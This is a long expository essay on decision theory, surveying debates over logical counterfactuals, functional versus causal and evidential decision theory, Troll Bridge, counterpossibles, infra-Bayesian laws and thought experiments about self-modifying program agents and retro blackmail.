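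Taylor lets the change run backwards in time, so her answer is closer to Horgan's backtracking than to Lewis's miracle. It therefore has the same problem with the smoking lesion as Horgan's. If I can infer from my choice what my programmers did, I can presumably also infer whether I have a lesion. For this reason, Taylor expects her theory to have a lot in common with EDT.

Demski also worries that backtracking could make an agent choose an action because of what it yields in a world the agent doesn't live in. Suppose an agent has learned from long experience that going left yields 10 and going right yields 5. To evaluate going right, it must imagine a world that produced a program that goes right despite all that evidence. Such a world might be very unusual, and going right might yield 100 there, so the agent could keep going right. Taylor replied that logical counterfactuals have a stranger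 consequence, because they require imagining that a program that perfectly maximises its payoff chooses the smaller one. Taylor finds it more natural to suppose that the program wasn't a perfect maximiser.

### Demski's case for equating the two

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski compares counterfactuals to probabilities. Mathematicians worked out the laws of probability by asking only which combinations of beliefs are coherent, without first agreeing on which beliefs are correct. Demski would treat counterfactual beliefs the same way, and he claims they face one very strong constraint. If what an agent thinks an act *would* bring about differs from what she expects *given* that she does it, he says one can construct a Dutch book against her, a series of bets she finds acceptable that can only lose her money.

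A small Newcomb problem illustrates the threat. The open box holds $1, the closed box holds $10 or nothing, and the predictor is perfect. A causal reasoner thinks she is equally likely to take one box or two. Given that she takes both, she expects $1. But she thinks that taking both would bring her

$1 + ½ × $10 = $6

A bookmaker trades tickets that pay one cent for every dollar the agent wins and are void if she takes one box. She will sell him a ticket for 2 cents, going by her conditional expectation. While she is choosing, she will buy an identical one for 5 cents if she prices it by what two-boxing would bring. If she takes both boxes, the tickets cancel out and she has lost 3 cents.

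She has a good defence if she already knows she will take both boxes. She then believes the closed box is empty, so both calculations give $1. The bookmaker can profit only while she gives each act some probability. Demski acknowledged in *CDT=EDT=UDT* that all his arguments for equating CDT and EDT seem to need the assumption that the agent does so. He has since stopped endorsing the direction that essay proposed, though he stands by most of its observations.

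He can't simply adopt EDT, because it fails on Troll Bridge. He instead lets counterfactual and conditional expectations agree in the real world without calculating one from the other. Suppose an agent's counterfactual expectation for crossing the bridge is 10. In the hypothetical where it has proved that crossing yields −10, its conditional expectation falls, but its counterfactual expectation need not. It can therefore still cross because crossing looks good, which isn't a dumb reason, so the bridge holds and the Löbian argument fails. Without a proof that crossing yields −10, the agent's conditional expectation can also be 10.

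We still need to explain why the two expectations should agree. Demski considers an agent that plays the small Newcomb problem repeatedly and starts out with causal counterfactuals. Suppose it takes one box as an experiment and wins $10. It concludes that taking both would have won $11. It will never see what two-boxing would have paid on that round, so it can believe this forever. If part of its reasoning bets that two-boxing would have paid only $1, that part is likely to lose the bet, even though two-boxing pays $1 every time the agent does it.

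Demski called a theory that tolerates this "permissive". He wanted a "restrictive" theory, in which experience would gradually bring counterfactuals into line with conditional expectations, but without restrictions so tight that Troll Bridge returns. He thought such a theory could largely solve the problem, but said he had not yet constructed one.

Earlier logical agents had to prove that their acts would meet some standard, which made Löb's theorem a serious obstacle. Some later work avoids the theorem by not requiring proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents preserve their own properties over time, and sketches positive results for agents that maximise expected utility, including several versions of UDT. These results concern whether an agent can trust its future self, not what it should expect if it acts otherwise.

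### Infra-Bayesian laws

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning for agents that can't describe their world exactly. An infra-Bayesian agent uses a set of probability distributions over what may happen, rather than the single distribution a Bayesian agent uses, and chooses the policy with the best worst case across that set.

In *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, a hypothesis about the world takes the form of a "law", which assigns a set of possible outcomes to each policy. The weights on those outcomes may add up to less than one, and the missing weight contributes nothing to the expected loss. This gives a simple way to write down a perfect predictor. Consider one environment in which the predictor expects one-boxing and another in which it expects two-boxing. If the agent does something the predictor didn't expect, that environment gets no weight. Measure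 losses from the $1,001,000 the agent would ideally like to win:

| | Predictor expects one box | Predictor expects two boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000 | no weight, so 0 | $1,000 |
| Take both | no weight, so 0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The agent takes one box. It never supposes that a fixed program returns something it doesn't return, because the law specifies what can happen under each policy. It agrees with EDT here, but it can pay in counterfactual mugging because it evaluates whole policies.

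*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) also discusses Newcomb's problem and claims that causal and evidential theories both misrepresent the causal structure of the environment. Causal theorists will reject this description of their view, since they deny that the act affects the contents of the box. One could also write a law in which the contents are the same for every policy, and an agent that used it would take both boxes. The formalism shows how to act on a link between policy and prediction once the hypothesis includes one, but leaves open whether an agent should count that link as a consequence of its choice.

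It is also unclear whether these agents can solve Troll Bridge. In an exchange under *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski says that the problem is interesting only for an agent whose beliefs respect logical proofs, and that infra-Bayesian agents aren't built to have such beliefs. When asked for a case in which this would hurt them, he could not give one. He thinks they could plausibly handle the bridge well by discarding hypotheses that fail there, but that we might not learn the correct reasoning from their success.

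## Imperfect copies and suppositions that contradict mathematics

Whether an agent searches for proofs or starts from a law, someone has to settle what else would be different if its program returned a different output. This is easiest when a predictor runs an exact copy of the agent, because the copy's output would change along with the agent's. But few predictors would run an exact copy.

### Predictors that only resemble the agent

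Bentham's Bulldog supposes that Newcomb's predictor runs a program that is reliable but not identical to the agent's. The agent's function in fact returns "one box", and he asks whether the predictor's program would have returned "both boxes" if the agent's function had. He asks the same question about his brother, a nearly exact copy of himself, and two successive versions of an AI model. He thinks there is no fact about what would happen in any of these cases, so an FDT agent has no basis for choosing unless the predictor simulates her exactly.

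Other predictors don't resemble the agent at all. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and that the predictor knows only where the agent comes from. He also imagines a predictor who has painted the transparent box in the agent's favourite colour, knowing she will struggle to leave it behind. An FDT agent would treat these links as correlations and take both boxes. Demski suggested to MacAskill that FDT's defenders could accept this result. MacAskill answers that doing so would remove much of the motivation for FDT, because people who favour one-boxing never cared how the predictor worked.

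MacAskill also objects that FDT makes an agent's choice switch suddenly. Suppose some physical trait makes people take one box and also causes the money to be there. An FDT agent takes both boxes. Now suppose somebody uses the trait to predict what the agent will do, and puts the money in. The FDT agent presumably takes one box. Other predictors fall between these cases because they only half understand what they are doing, and at some point a tiny difference must change the agent's choice.

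A switch like this isn't necessarily a fault, because she can be unsure whether the prediction depends on her function. Let c be her credence that it does. If it does, the prediction matches her choice. If it doesn't, she thinks the box is full with probability p whatever she chooses.

EU(one box) = c × $1,000,000 + (1 − c) × p × $1,000,000

EU(both boxes) = (1 − c) × p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

One-boxing is better when c is above 0.001. As predictors become less like her, c falls gradually, and she switches to two-boxing once it drops below that threshold, as in any comparison of expected utilities. She therefore doesn't need an exact copy. But her uncertainty makes sense only if there is a fact for her to be uncertain about, and Bentham's Bulldog denies that there is.

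### When every counterpossible is true

What a function returns for a given input is a mathematical fact and could not have been otherwise. If the agent's function returns "one box", any counterfactual that supposes it returns "both" is therefore a counterpossible.

On the orthodox view, all counterpossibles are true. Williamson defends this view in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*. In his opening example, he accepts both "If whales were fish, their behaviour would be different" and "If whales were fish, their behaviour would be the same", although they seem incompatible, because whales are mammals by nature and could not have been fish.

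His main argument uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. A counterfactual's truth depends on what happens in the possible worlds where its first half is true. If the first half is impossible, there are no such worlds, so nothing distinguishes one counterpossible from another and they must all have the same truth value. The counterpossible "if whales were fish, whales would be fish" is trivially true, so they are all true.

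Most people's first reaction is different. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes tried to square the circle, which is impossible. It seems obvious that if he had secretly succeeded, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared. Williamson agrees, but says it is also true that they *would* have cared. He thinks we reject the second claim because we rely on a rule of thumb that usually works but fails here. He compares the claim to "every golden mountain is in Africa", which sounds false but is true because there are no golden mountains.

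Orthodoxy would leave an FDT agent with nothing to compare. Suppose her function returns "one box". Then if it had returned "both", box B would have been empty, and it would also have been full. If we read the hooked arrow in her formula as the probability that such a conditional is true, both outcomes get a probability of 1, and two-boxing is worth

1 × $1,001,000 + 1 × $1,000 = $1,002,000

which is more than the boxes can hold. Not knowing her own output doesn't help. Suppose she thinks it 50% likely that her function returns "both", and the predictor is 99% accurate. "If it returned 'both', the box would be full" is true whenever it doesn't return "both", so she gives that conditional a probability of 0.505. She gives the corresponding conditional about an empty box 0.995. The two add up to 1.5. A spurious proof exploits the same kind of conditional.

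Schwarz raises a similar worry in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Mathematicians often suppose something false, such as that there is a largest prime, to derive a contradiction from it. If an FDT agent's suppositions worked that way, she could conclude that the second box would contain a round square. MacAskill suspects that a world where 6288 + 1048 is not 7336 would have no atoms or electrons, since the laws of nature rely on mathematics. Yudkowsky and Soares don't want her to imagine either kind of situation.

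Opponents of orthodoxy add impossible worlds to the possible ones and count some as closer to ours than others. An FDT agent could then say that, in the closest world where her function returns "both", the box is empty and arithmetic is otherwise normal. Williamson replies that counterfactuals are normally about things themselves, however we name them. Hesperus and Phosphorus are both the planet Venus, so what would happen if Hesperus exploded is what would happen if Phosphorus did. Likewise, to suppose that 6288 + 1048 is 7337 is to suppose that 7336 is 7337, which makes nonsense of all arithmetic. An FDT agent therefore needs a kind of supposition that depends on how she describes her function. Williamson expects descriptions to matter in this way for claims about what people believe or have evidence for, but not for claims about what would have happened.

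### Whichever algorithm I have

Kocurek argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that most agents never need to suppose anything impossible. He is a causal theorist, but for the sake of argument he grants that FDT gives the right answers in the standard cases.

His argument depends on an ambiguity. Suppose the winning number in a lottery was 7. "The winning number could have been even" is true if it means that a different number could have won, but false if it means that 7 could have been even. Philosophers call the first reading *de dicto* and the second *de re*. "My decision algorithm could have returned 'both'" is ambiguous in the same way. The *de re* reading is about the particular function I actually have, which couldn't have returned anything else. The *de dicto* reading is about whichever algorithm I have, and the supposition is then contingent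 because I could have had a different one.

Kocurek thinks the *de dicto* reading arguably gives FDT's defenders the answers they want. If I had an algorithm that returned "both", the predictor would probably have noticed and left box B empty, so I should take one box. If I had one that returned "flee", Death's book would have listed me in Aleppo, so I should stay in Damascus. Having a different algorithm wouldn't have changed whether I was born with a lesion, so I should smoke.

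He also argues that the *de re* reading is irrelevant to most people. They don't know which function describes their deliberation, so they have little use for knowing what would follow if some particular function had a different output. The impossible supposition matters only to an agent who satisfies a condition he calls Counterfactual Robustness. Let δ be the algorithm she actually has, and δ̂ whichever algorithm she has in the situation she is imagining. In simplified notation, the condition is

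P(δ̂ = δ ‖ δ̂ returns a) = P(δ̂ = δ ‖ δ returns a) = 1

where the double bar means "on the supposition that". On either supposition, she is certain that she would still have δ. Given some modest further assumptions, the two readings then lead to the same probabilities, and she can't avoid the impossible one.

Kocurek allows that a few humans might meet this condition, perhaps after years of therapy or a series of brain scans. A decision theorist might also meet it if she is convinced that she would follow her favourite theory whatever it told her to do. The more important exception is an artificial agent that can read its own source code, since FDT was designed with such agents in mind.

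Even an agent like that can avoid the problem, because the condition requires more than knowledge of one's code. Taylor's robot knows that its code is A but supposes that it would have had code B if it had acted differently. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* similarly replaces the agent's function f with another function f′, which returns the other output and resembles f in ways still to be specified. The agent may first have to erase some of what she knows. Someone who sees a full box in the transparent Newcomb problem, and knows that the predictor is perfect, can consistently suppose only that she takes one box. If she erases what she has seen, she can compare two consistent cases, a one-boxer with a full box and a two-boxer with an empty one.

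She can also erase too much. Suppose one-boxers later choose between $1,000 and $2,000, while two-boxers choose between nothing and $10 million. If she has erased the fact that she maximises her winnings, she can't tell what one-boxing or two-boxing is worth, because she doesn't know how she will choose later. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* has her compare entire policies instead.

The *de dicto* reading has a problem that doesn't arise in Kocurek's examples. In Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus, he supposes that the predictor has a reliable indicator of the agent's algorithm, so a different algorithm would have left different evidence. A twin in another room has no such evidence, so Kocurek's reading, like Taylor's proposal, leaves open whether my twin's algorithm would have changed along with mine. If it wouldn't have, I should take one box but defect against her, as an updateless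 CDT agent would.

### Coherent credences about the impossible

If an agent does need the impossible supposition, Schwarz doubts that her credences under it would still obey the laws of probability. Suppose her function really returns "one box" and she imagines it returning "both". She presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, since otherwise she couldn't calculate anything. But elementary arithmetic entails that her function does not return "both", so she is certain of arithmetic and also of something it rules out, which no ordinary probability function allows. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that Joyce's theorem can be adapted to FDT, but the theorem assumes that an agent's credences stay coherent under a supposition.

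Kocurek states the problem in its simplest form. An agent who supposes "A and not-A" gives probability 1 to both A and not-A, but the probability of not-A should be one minus the probability of A.

He replies that this runs together two languages. The theorist who states the laws of probability uses "not" in its classical sense. The agent may use her own "not" differently, especially while she is supposing something impossible. Take an intuitionist, a logician who doesn't accept every sentence of the form "A or not A". She may not be certain of such a sentence in her own language, but a theorist can still describe her credences with a probability function in which A and its classical negation add up to 1. Kocurek therefore writes the theorist's "not" and "and" as − and ∩, and the agent's as ¬ and ∧. If P\* describes her credences while she supposes a contradiction,

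P\*(A ∧ ¬A) = 1, but P\*(A ∩ −A) = 0

Her supposition has changed what *her* words mean, so the theorist can describe her state without contradiction.

This also suggests that she could find out which counterpossibles are true by looking for reinterpretations of her words that make the supposition true and checking whether they make the conclusion true as well. Kocurek and Ethan Jerzak have shown that, in a simple language, this approach gives the same logic as impossible worlds.

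The reply answers Schwarz's formal worry, but an FDT agent also needs to know *which* reinterpretation to use. Suppose she reinterprets "what my function returns" to refer to "both". She could reinterpret "what the predictor's program returns" in the same way, making the box empty, or leave that phrase alone, making the box full. Both interpretations are coherent. Kocurek says context determines which ones are reasonable, and concedes that in a sense the problem remains.

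Schwarz also asks about a case where FDT in fact returns B for one decision problem and B′ for another. When an agent supposes that FDT returns A for the first problem, may she assume that it still returns B′ for the second? If not, she might choose an act in the first problem because of the gains from its supposed effects on the second. Holding the laws of probability fixed doesn't determine what else would change under the supposition.

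Kocurek suggests that artificial agents could learn from experience which assumptions about dependence earn them the most. This might work when predictors examine the agents. An agent whose assumptions led it to take one box would find more full boxes, and its designers would keep those assumptions. But a causal theorist designing an agent would choose the same assumptions, because they would cause the predictor to fill the box more often. The method therefore provides useful assumptions without showing that they are true.

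### The calculator with reversed minus signs

MacAskill doubts that physical systems have definite functions, as the discussion so far has assumed of the agent. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. If the sign means there what it means here, the machine works out the sum and then reverses its sign, so it runs a different algorithm from ours. If people there use the sign for positive numbers, it runs the same algorithm in a different notation. In his view there are only two physical processes, and no further fact about whether they "really" run the same algorithm. He concludes that whether an FDT agent should take one box depends on an arbitrary choice about how to read the predictor's symbols.

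The example doesn't quite support that conclusion. Suppose the predictor's machine prints "both" whenever the agent's function returns "one box", and "one box" whenever it returns "both". An assistant who knows about the reversal fills the box when the machine prints "both". Whether we say the machine runs the agent's algorithm in a different notation or runs another algorithm with the opposite output, the machine would print "both" and the box would be full if the agent's function returned "one box". The agent needs a reliable translation between the two outputs, but she doesn't have to decide whether the algorithms are the same.

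MacAskill's second example causes more trouble. According to most accounts of computation, a physical process runs an algorithm if we can match its states to the algorithm's steps, and with enough ingenuity we can match almost any process to almost any algorithm. If part of the US economy happened to match the agent's algorithm, she would have to suppose that her choice changed the economy too.

A commenter under Bentham's Bulldog's essay recommends the philosopher David Chalmers's account of implementation and says that the two calculators run the same algorithm with different labels. Roughly, Chalmers requires the parts of a system to affect each other as the algorithm specifies, even for inputs the system never receives. An accidental match over a few years of economic history would fail that test. But a stricter test of sameness doesn't settle how the agent should treat a predictor whose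 program is only similar.

Bentham's Bulldog also tries to derive a paradox. In the example, I play a prisoner's dilemma against someone who has been psychologically identical to me until now, and she will defect. If I ought to defect as well, we run the same algorithm, so I ought to cooperate. But then we run different algorithms, so I ought to defect. The paradox arises only if matching choices make two algorithms the same. If sameness depends on how we each work, whether we run the same algorithm is settled before either of us chooses. If we do, I will defect, although we would both have done better if our algorithm had returned "cooperate".

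### Whether anything lies beyond correlation

Bentham's Bulldog's main argument is that an FDT agent must either reason about impossible worlds or ask what she would expect if she *learned* that her algorithm returns "one box". He says the second option turns FDT into updateless EDT. Suppose a gene is common among two-boxers, and the predictor looks only at the gene. If the agent learned that her algorithm takes one box, she would expect not to have the gene, so by this reasoning she should take one box, although FDT's defenders wanted her to take both.

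An FDT agent might count only what she would learn about *other algorithms*, which excludes genes and lesions. Bentham's Bulldog answers with a modified smoking lesion case in which the lesion itself does no harm. A separate algorithm checks whether people have the lesion and, if they do, damages their health and makes them more inclined to smoke. That algorithm's output is correlated with the agent's, so she again abstains from smoking. She therefore needs a measure of how closely two algorithms are connected that uses neither the correlation between their outputs nor irrelevant similarities, such as a shared sense of humour. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is no such measure, and that without one FDT has no content.

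Some logical theorists would not mind the first half of this dilemma. MacDermott and colleagues already think updateless EDT, which needs no impossible suppositions, can probably replace FDT. Logical theorists who made this change would have to give up the claim that they handle the smoking lesion better, but losing that claim matters less if the lesion problem is badly defined.

The second half overstates the case. Suppose the predictor's program differs from mine only in a routine for choosing restaurants, which neither program uses to choose boxes. Somebody who reads both programs can prove that they will make the same choice, even if she doesn't know what it will be. Her proof doesn't rely on statistics or a superficial resemblance. She could not do the same with the gene, because she would have to observe how people with and without it behave.

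So at least one kind of connection between algorithms is more than correlation. It is less clear how to extend it to a brother, or to a rough model of the agent that reaches its answer in a different way. The connection also disappears once the outputs are known. If both programs return "one box", anyone can prove that they agree by running both, however little they have in common. To use this kind of connection, the agent has to reason as if she did not yet know the outputs.

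### Forgetting that one is in the city

*Operationalizing FDT* (2026) tries to define a *logical intervention*, the counterpart of Pearl's do operator for a graph that contains logical facts. It justifies including logical causes as well as physical ones partly with a case where causal reasoning seems to go wrong. Someone simulates a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances, and each simulation can press a button. If at least two press it, the agent gets $1,000. If exactly one does, she loses $1. A causal reasoner who expects not to press considers pressing in one simulation only, and is put off by the $1 penalty, even though identical deterministic copies can never bring it about.

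When an agent intervenes on an act in an ordinary causal graph, she cuts the arrows into it. We could also require her to forget any effects of the act she has observed, but this would change nothing, because effects come later than their causes and she can't have observed them yet.

In a logical graph, the extra step of forgetting can change what the agent does. In the version of Parfit's hitchhiker in *Operationalizing FDT*, being saved is worth 1,000 and paying costs 1. The agent's choice is the variable "does my algorithm pay?", and an arrow leads from it to "I am in town", because the driver saves only people who will pay. She is already in town, so she has observed an effect of the choice she is still making. If she keeps that observation, paying is worth 999 and refusing is worth 1,000, so she refuses. If she forgets it, paying is still worth 999, but refusing is worth 0 because the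 driver would have left her behind, so she pays. An agent who has not committed beforehand therefore pays only if the logical intervention includes forgetting.

The hitchhiker must forget that she is in town but remember that the driver saves only people who pay. *Operationalizing FDT* gives no general method for removing a logical fact while keeping its connections to other facts.

The agent also forgets only what depends on her choice. In the version of counterfactual mugging that uses a digit of pi, the digit doesn't depend on her choice, so an agent who has computed it still remembers it and refuses to pay. Making her pay would require a separate rule that she follow the policy she would have chosen before computing the digit.

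The complete proposal also has a rule that she never updates on observations. Without it, she would double-count in Sleeping Beauty's bets, as an evidential reasoner does. But she may still become more confident of a mathematical claim by working through an argument for it. Multiplying two numbers in her head counts as reasoning, while reading the product off a calculator counts as an observation. *Operationalizing FDT* calls this boundary between reasoning and observation "arbitrary and ugly".

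### Three ways to find logical causes

The agent still has to know where the arrows go. *Operationalizing FDT* starts from the intuition that some logical facts cause others, for example that "my algorithm takes one box" causes "the predictor puts in a million" and not the other way round. It proposes to find such arrows through conditional independence, as statisticians do with physical causes. If two machines run the same function and each sometimes makes a random error, their outputs are correlated. But someone who already knows what the function returns learns nothing more about one machine's output from the other's. One would expect this pattern if the function's output were a common cause of both machines' outputs.

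The pattern doesn't determine the graph by itself, because it would also fit a graph in which the first machine's output caused the function's output, which caused the second machine's. *Operationalizing FDT* acknowledges this but predicts that having many variables will usually settle which graph is right. Suppose cosmic rays sometimes corrupt the first machine. The rays are independent of what the function returns, but once we see the machine's output, learning that a ray struck changes what we think the function returned. This shows that the arrows from the function and the rays both point into the machine's output. If the machines never erred, we would have no such evidence. A perfect predictor is therefore the hardest kind to place in the graph, although philosophers usually treat it as the simplest.

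To test for independence, one also needs probabilities for logical facts that are not already 0 or 1. *Operationalizing FDT* makes three proposals.

The first uses the agent's own model of the world. Any agent with limited computing power is uncertain about some mathematics, so she needs a joint probability distribution over logical facts anyway and can look for dependencies in it. This fails for facts she already knows, so she must also be able to return to an earlier state or erase the arguments that convinced her of them.

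In the second proposal, the model is a logical inductor, a program that carries out logical induction in steps. The agent can return to a step before the inductor had determined the facts in question. But the dependencies she finds may vary with the step she picks. A similar problem arose when Omega bet on a digit of pi, where the right amount of ignorance was unclear.

The third compares arguments instead of beliefs. In information theory, two strings share information if the shortest program that prints both is shorter than the shortest programs for each put together. By analogy, two logical facts A and B depend on each other when

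length of shortest proof of (A and B) < length for A + length for B

For example, if the predictor's program differs from mine only in how it chooses restaurants, the same reasoning proves most of what we need to know about both. *Operationalizing FDT* would extend this idea to heuristic arguments, since people often become confident of mathematical claims without proof. The advantage of this approach is that we don't have to pretend not to know the conclusions, because two proofs can overlap even when we know what both prove.

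This is the most direct answer to Bentham's Bulldog, who asked for a connection between algorithms that is neither a correlation nor a superficial similarity. It also comes in degrees, so it could cover imperfect copies. A commenter asked whether it misses negative dependence, where one fact makes another less likely. The reply was that having a proof of A can never make B harder to prove. That is true, but it means the agent can learn from the measure only how strongly two facts are connected. A machine that copies her output and one that reverses it would both share most of their proofs with her. She still needs to know what each machine would have printed if her function had returned something else.

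None of the three proposals builds the graph from nothing. *Operationalizing FDT* tells the agent to start with an intuitive guess about what causes what, check it for the expected independencies, and revise it until it has them. It concedes that a proper formal theory would not rely on the guess.

### XOR blackmail and its logical version

XOR blackmail shows why one might want logical causes rather than just correlations. The predictor writes only to people who will pay and have no termites, or who won't pay and have them. Suppose 1% of houses have termites and the predictor never errs.

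| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who would pay | no letter, loses $1,000,000 | gets the letter, pays $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Someone who wouldn't | gets the letter, loses $1,000,000 | no letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

Among people who receive the letter, only those who refuse to pay have termites, so an EDT agent pays. The predictor creates this correlation by choosing whom to write to. Across all houses, payers and refusers have termites equally often, and payers are $990 worse off on average.

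In the logical graph, one arrow runs from the termites to the letter and another from the agent's function to the letter, but no arrow connects the function and the termites. Because the letter is downstream of her choice, she doesn't condition on it when she evaluates a logical intervention. Her choice is then no longer correlated with the termites, so she refuses to pay.

An updateless EDT agent also refuses, so distinguishing it from an FDT agent requires a case where the correlation comes from reasoning instead of a letter. In the logical version in *Operationalizing FDT*, early in life, before you have thought about updatelessness, you find a proof that you will either die soon or set fire to $10, but not both. You also find that burning the money is not a logical cause of your survival.

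The answer depends on whether the agent cuts the arrows into her choice. If she leaves them in place, she can reason from burning the money back to whatever logical facts would lead her to burn it, and from those to her survival. If she cuts them, she can infer nothing from her choice about how long she will live. With either approach, she can remember or forget what lies downstream.

| | Pays the driver | Burns the $10 |
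|---|---|---|
| Cuts the arrows, remembers | no | no |
| Cuts the arrows, forgets | yes | no |
| Leaves the arrows, remembers (EDT) | no | yes |
| Leaves the arrows, forgets | yes | yes |

*Operationalizing FDT* leaves open whether the second or the fourth of these is right. An agent who refuses to burn the money can say that burning it wouldn't cause her to live, a reason that requires logical causes. She could also say that she would have committed to refusing before she found the proof, but that reason doesn't require logical causes, and an updateless evidential theorist can give it too.

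It is also unclear whether anyone could be in this position. In ordinary XOR blackmail, the agent learns from a trustworthy letter that paying and termites are linked. In the logical version she has to deduce the link, and it is hard to see how she could prove that she will either die or burn $10 unless one of these depended on the other. If she couldn't, the case meant to separate logical from evidential dependence is impossible. Some theorists might still want a verdict on it, because they think whether a choice is right shouldn't depend on whether a conceivable situation turns out to be contradictory.

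## Agents that rewrite themselves or weigh both theories

An agent who knew every arrow in the logical graph would still have to decide whether to base her choices on it. If she finds both kinds of counterfactual convincing, she might try to keep both. She could use causal counterfactuals to judge acts and logical ones to judge what kind of agent to be or to build. Or, if she is unsure which theory is right, she could give each some weight in every decision.

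### A rewrite between two predictors

In one thought experiment, a CDT agent is a computer program. On Monday a predictor examines it and fills one pair of Newcomb boxes. On Tuesday the agent can rewrite its own code. On Wednesday a second predictor examines it and fills another pair, and on Thursday the agent chooses from both pairs. Each predictor is right 99% of the time, and Monday's predictor accounts for any changes the agent will make on Tuesday.

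The agent's new code can still influence Wednesday's prediction but not Monday's, so the agent writes a rule to take one box from Wednesday's pair and both boxes from Monday's. This is like the CDT agent who would sign a contract to one-box before the prediction but not after it.

| Rule for Thursday | Average from Monday's pair | Average from Wednesday's pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both boxes from each pair | $11,000 | $11,000 | $22,000 |
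| Both from Monday's, one from Wednesday's | $11,000 | $990,000 | $1,001,000 |
| One box from each pair | $990,000 | $990,000 | $1,980,000 |

An FDT agent takes one box from each pair without rewriting itself. The CDT agent agrees that such agents average $1,980,000. It denies only that it could have matched that average by writing a different rule on Tuesday, because Monday's box was almost certainly empty by then.

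Soares and Fallenstein describe the same pattern in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy. If the agent can rewrite itself before it is copied, it makes itself cooperate, because both copies will inherit the change. If it misses that chance, neither copy makes the change later, because each treats the other's choice as independent of its own. In general, a CDT agent that can rewrite itself at a time t becomes an agent that always does what was best according to the causal counterfactuals at t, so it will do well in Newcomb-like problems that begin after t and badly in those that began before.

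The agent's preferences stay the same throughout. Soares and Fallenstein use the term "optimization target" for an agent's preferences together with its way of constructing counterfactuals. A CDT agent's target changes over time because its choices can affect less with each passing moment. The agent stops this change by rewriting itself.

So the agent didn't need logical counterfactuals to decide what kind of agent to be on Wednesday. They would have mattered only for Monday's boxes. People who build agents don't always need them either. Soares and Fallenstein agree that an engineer who can edit one of two copies just before they play should make it defect. The other copy wouldn't change, because her edit isn't an output of the program the copies share.

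### Recommending one's own replacement

In *On choosing how to choose*, Pettigrew (2023) calls a decision theory self-recommending if, when used to choose a decision theory, it permits choosing itself. He argues that failing this test counts against a theory. His targets are alternatives to expected utility theory, but a CDT agent who expects to meet a predictor also has reason to become a different kind of agent first. Yudkowsky and Soares hold this inconsistency over time against CDT, while Burgess and Joyce accept it. Yudkowsky and Soares add that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it should be rational to perform the act predictably without the binding. Binding yourself takes foresight and can use up resources.

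A causal theorist who agrees with Burgess and Joyce can say that rewriting herself on Tuesday has excellent effects, while taking one box on Thursday loses her $1,000. Since these are different acts, she sees no reason why her verdicts on them should match.

Chappell, in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, supports this position with a story adapted from Parfit. Tom always carries out his threats, whatever the cost to himself, and everybody can see this. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines his shoes. Joe shines them, then takes a pill that makes him ignore all threats. Everybody can see this too, so Tom leaves him alone. Then Tom has a mental glitch and threatens him again. Joe ignores the threat and the bomb goes off. Chappell thinks Joe was right to take the pill but still foolish to ignore the threat.

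A logical theorist can call Joe unlucky, just as she would call someone who takes Left in Bomb unlucky. But the story shows that the causal theorist isn't contradicting herself, because Joe had a causal reason to take the pill and later a causal reason to wish it would wear off.

Chappell also imagines a demon who tortures anyone whose rationality exceeds some minimal level. Whatever rationality is, a rational person who heard about this demon would want to become less rational. So even the correct theory could sometimes fail to recommend itself. A commenter answers, in effect, that the demon is unfair by the logical theorists' standard, which causal theorists don't have to accept. Recommending itself also proves little about a theory, since a rule that forbids its followers from ever changing it would recommend itself too.

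In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz offers causal theorists another way to avoid the apparent conflict. On this account, an agent who binds herself turns her future self into an automaton that carries out her plan. She later takes one box without deciding to, so her one-boxing doesn't count as a rational decision. This fits a line of code that simply picks up one box, but it is less convincing for the agent that Soares and Fallenstein describe, which still compares its options on Thursday, using Tuesday's counterfactuals.

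### When it was always too late

An agent who has already met her predictor can't use an early commitment. In Soares and Fallenstein's "retro blackmail" problem, the blackmailer with the $150 million virus obtains a copy of the agent's original source code, and the agent can then rewrite itself before he decides whether to attack. He attacks only if he is confident that the agent will pay him $100 million.

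The agent would be safe if the blackmailer expected it to commit to refusing. But he forms his expectation by working out what the original code would do, and a CDT agent treats this as independent of its own choice. If the original code would make the commitment, he won't attack, whatever the agent does. If it wouldn't, he will attack, and an agent that has committed to refusing will lose $150 million when it could have lost $100 million. So the CDT agent makes no commitment, and the blackmailer, who foresees this, attacks and gets his money. If the agent were certain that the original code wouldn't commit, it would even pay $49 million to avoid a patch that made it refuse.

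Deciding earlier wouldn't help, because the agent's choices have had no causal effect on the stored code since the agent started running. Only its programmers could have protected it. A CDT agent that chose whole policies would also pay. An FDT agent reasons that the original code will reach the same conclusion it does, so it commits to refusing and nobody attacks. A CDT agent could have reason to do the same only if it suspected that it was the version inside the blackmailer's prediction.

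This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to judge acts causally and dispositions logically, because adopting a disposition is itself an act. In retro blackmail, making the commitment is a bad act by causal standards but gives the agent a good disposition by logical standards. The agent must either make it or not, and using separate standards for acts and dispositions doesn't settle which one applies to that choice.

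Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant of FDT in which the agent asks how well she would do if she used some other decision function, then imitates the best one. This variant still needs a logical counterfactual. The predictor has modelled the function she actually has, which is the one making the comparison, so to get the right answer in Newcomb's problem she must suppose that the prediction would have matched the function she is considering.

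### Logical decision theory as a theory of commitment

The proposal to treat the logical theorists' advice as cooperation with one's past self requires a single general commitment, made now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to doing. Decision theorists would still study which acts are rational, while commitment theorists would study when to bind one's future self to act otherwise. The agent would still take Left in Bomb, but nobody would have to claim that burning to death is the rational choice.

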